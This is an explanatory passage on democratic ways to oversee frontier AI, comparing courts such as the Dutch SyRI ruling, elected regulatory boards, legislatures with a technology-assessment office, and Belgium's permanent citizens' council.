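Courts can halt a programme. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that searched personal data for signs of benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Campaign groups and a trade union had brought the case. Judges can protect minorities by blocking a popular policy, but only if the policy breaks the law, so no court could have ruled on whether looking for benefit fraud was a good use of public money.

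Voters could also elect an AI oversight board. About ten American states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, and in November 2025 Georgia's voters removed two of theirs after bills rose sharply. Voters can't remove members of a citizens' assembly this way. But few people follow such elections closely, and AI companies' political groups could spend heavily on them.

Only a legislature can make a safety test compulsory for every developer in the country and fund an agency to run it. Legislators need enough knowledge to question experts, and the US Congress made it harder for its members to do so when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Setting up a similar office would probably give voters more control over frontier AI than a single citizens' assembly could.

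A legislature can also give assemblies a permanent role. Since 2019 the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a standing council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, that decides which subjects assemblies discuss. Politicians can still reject what an assembly recommends, but they have to debate it with the members and give their reasons in public.
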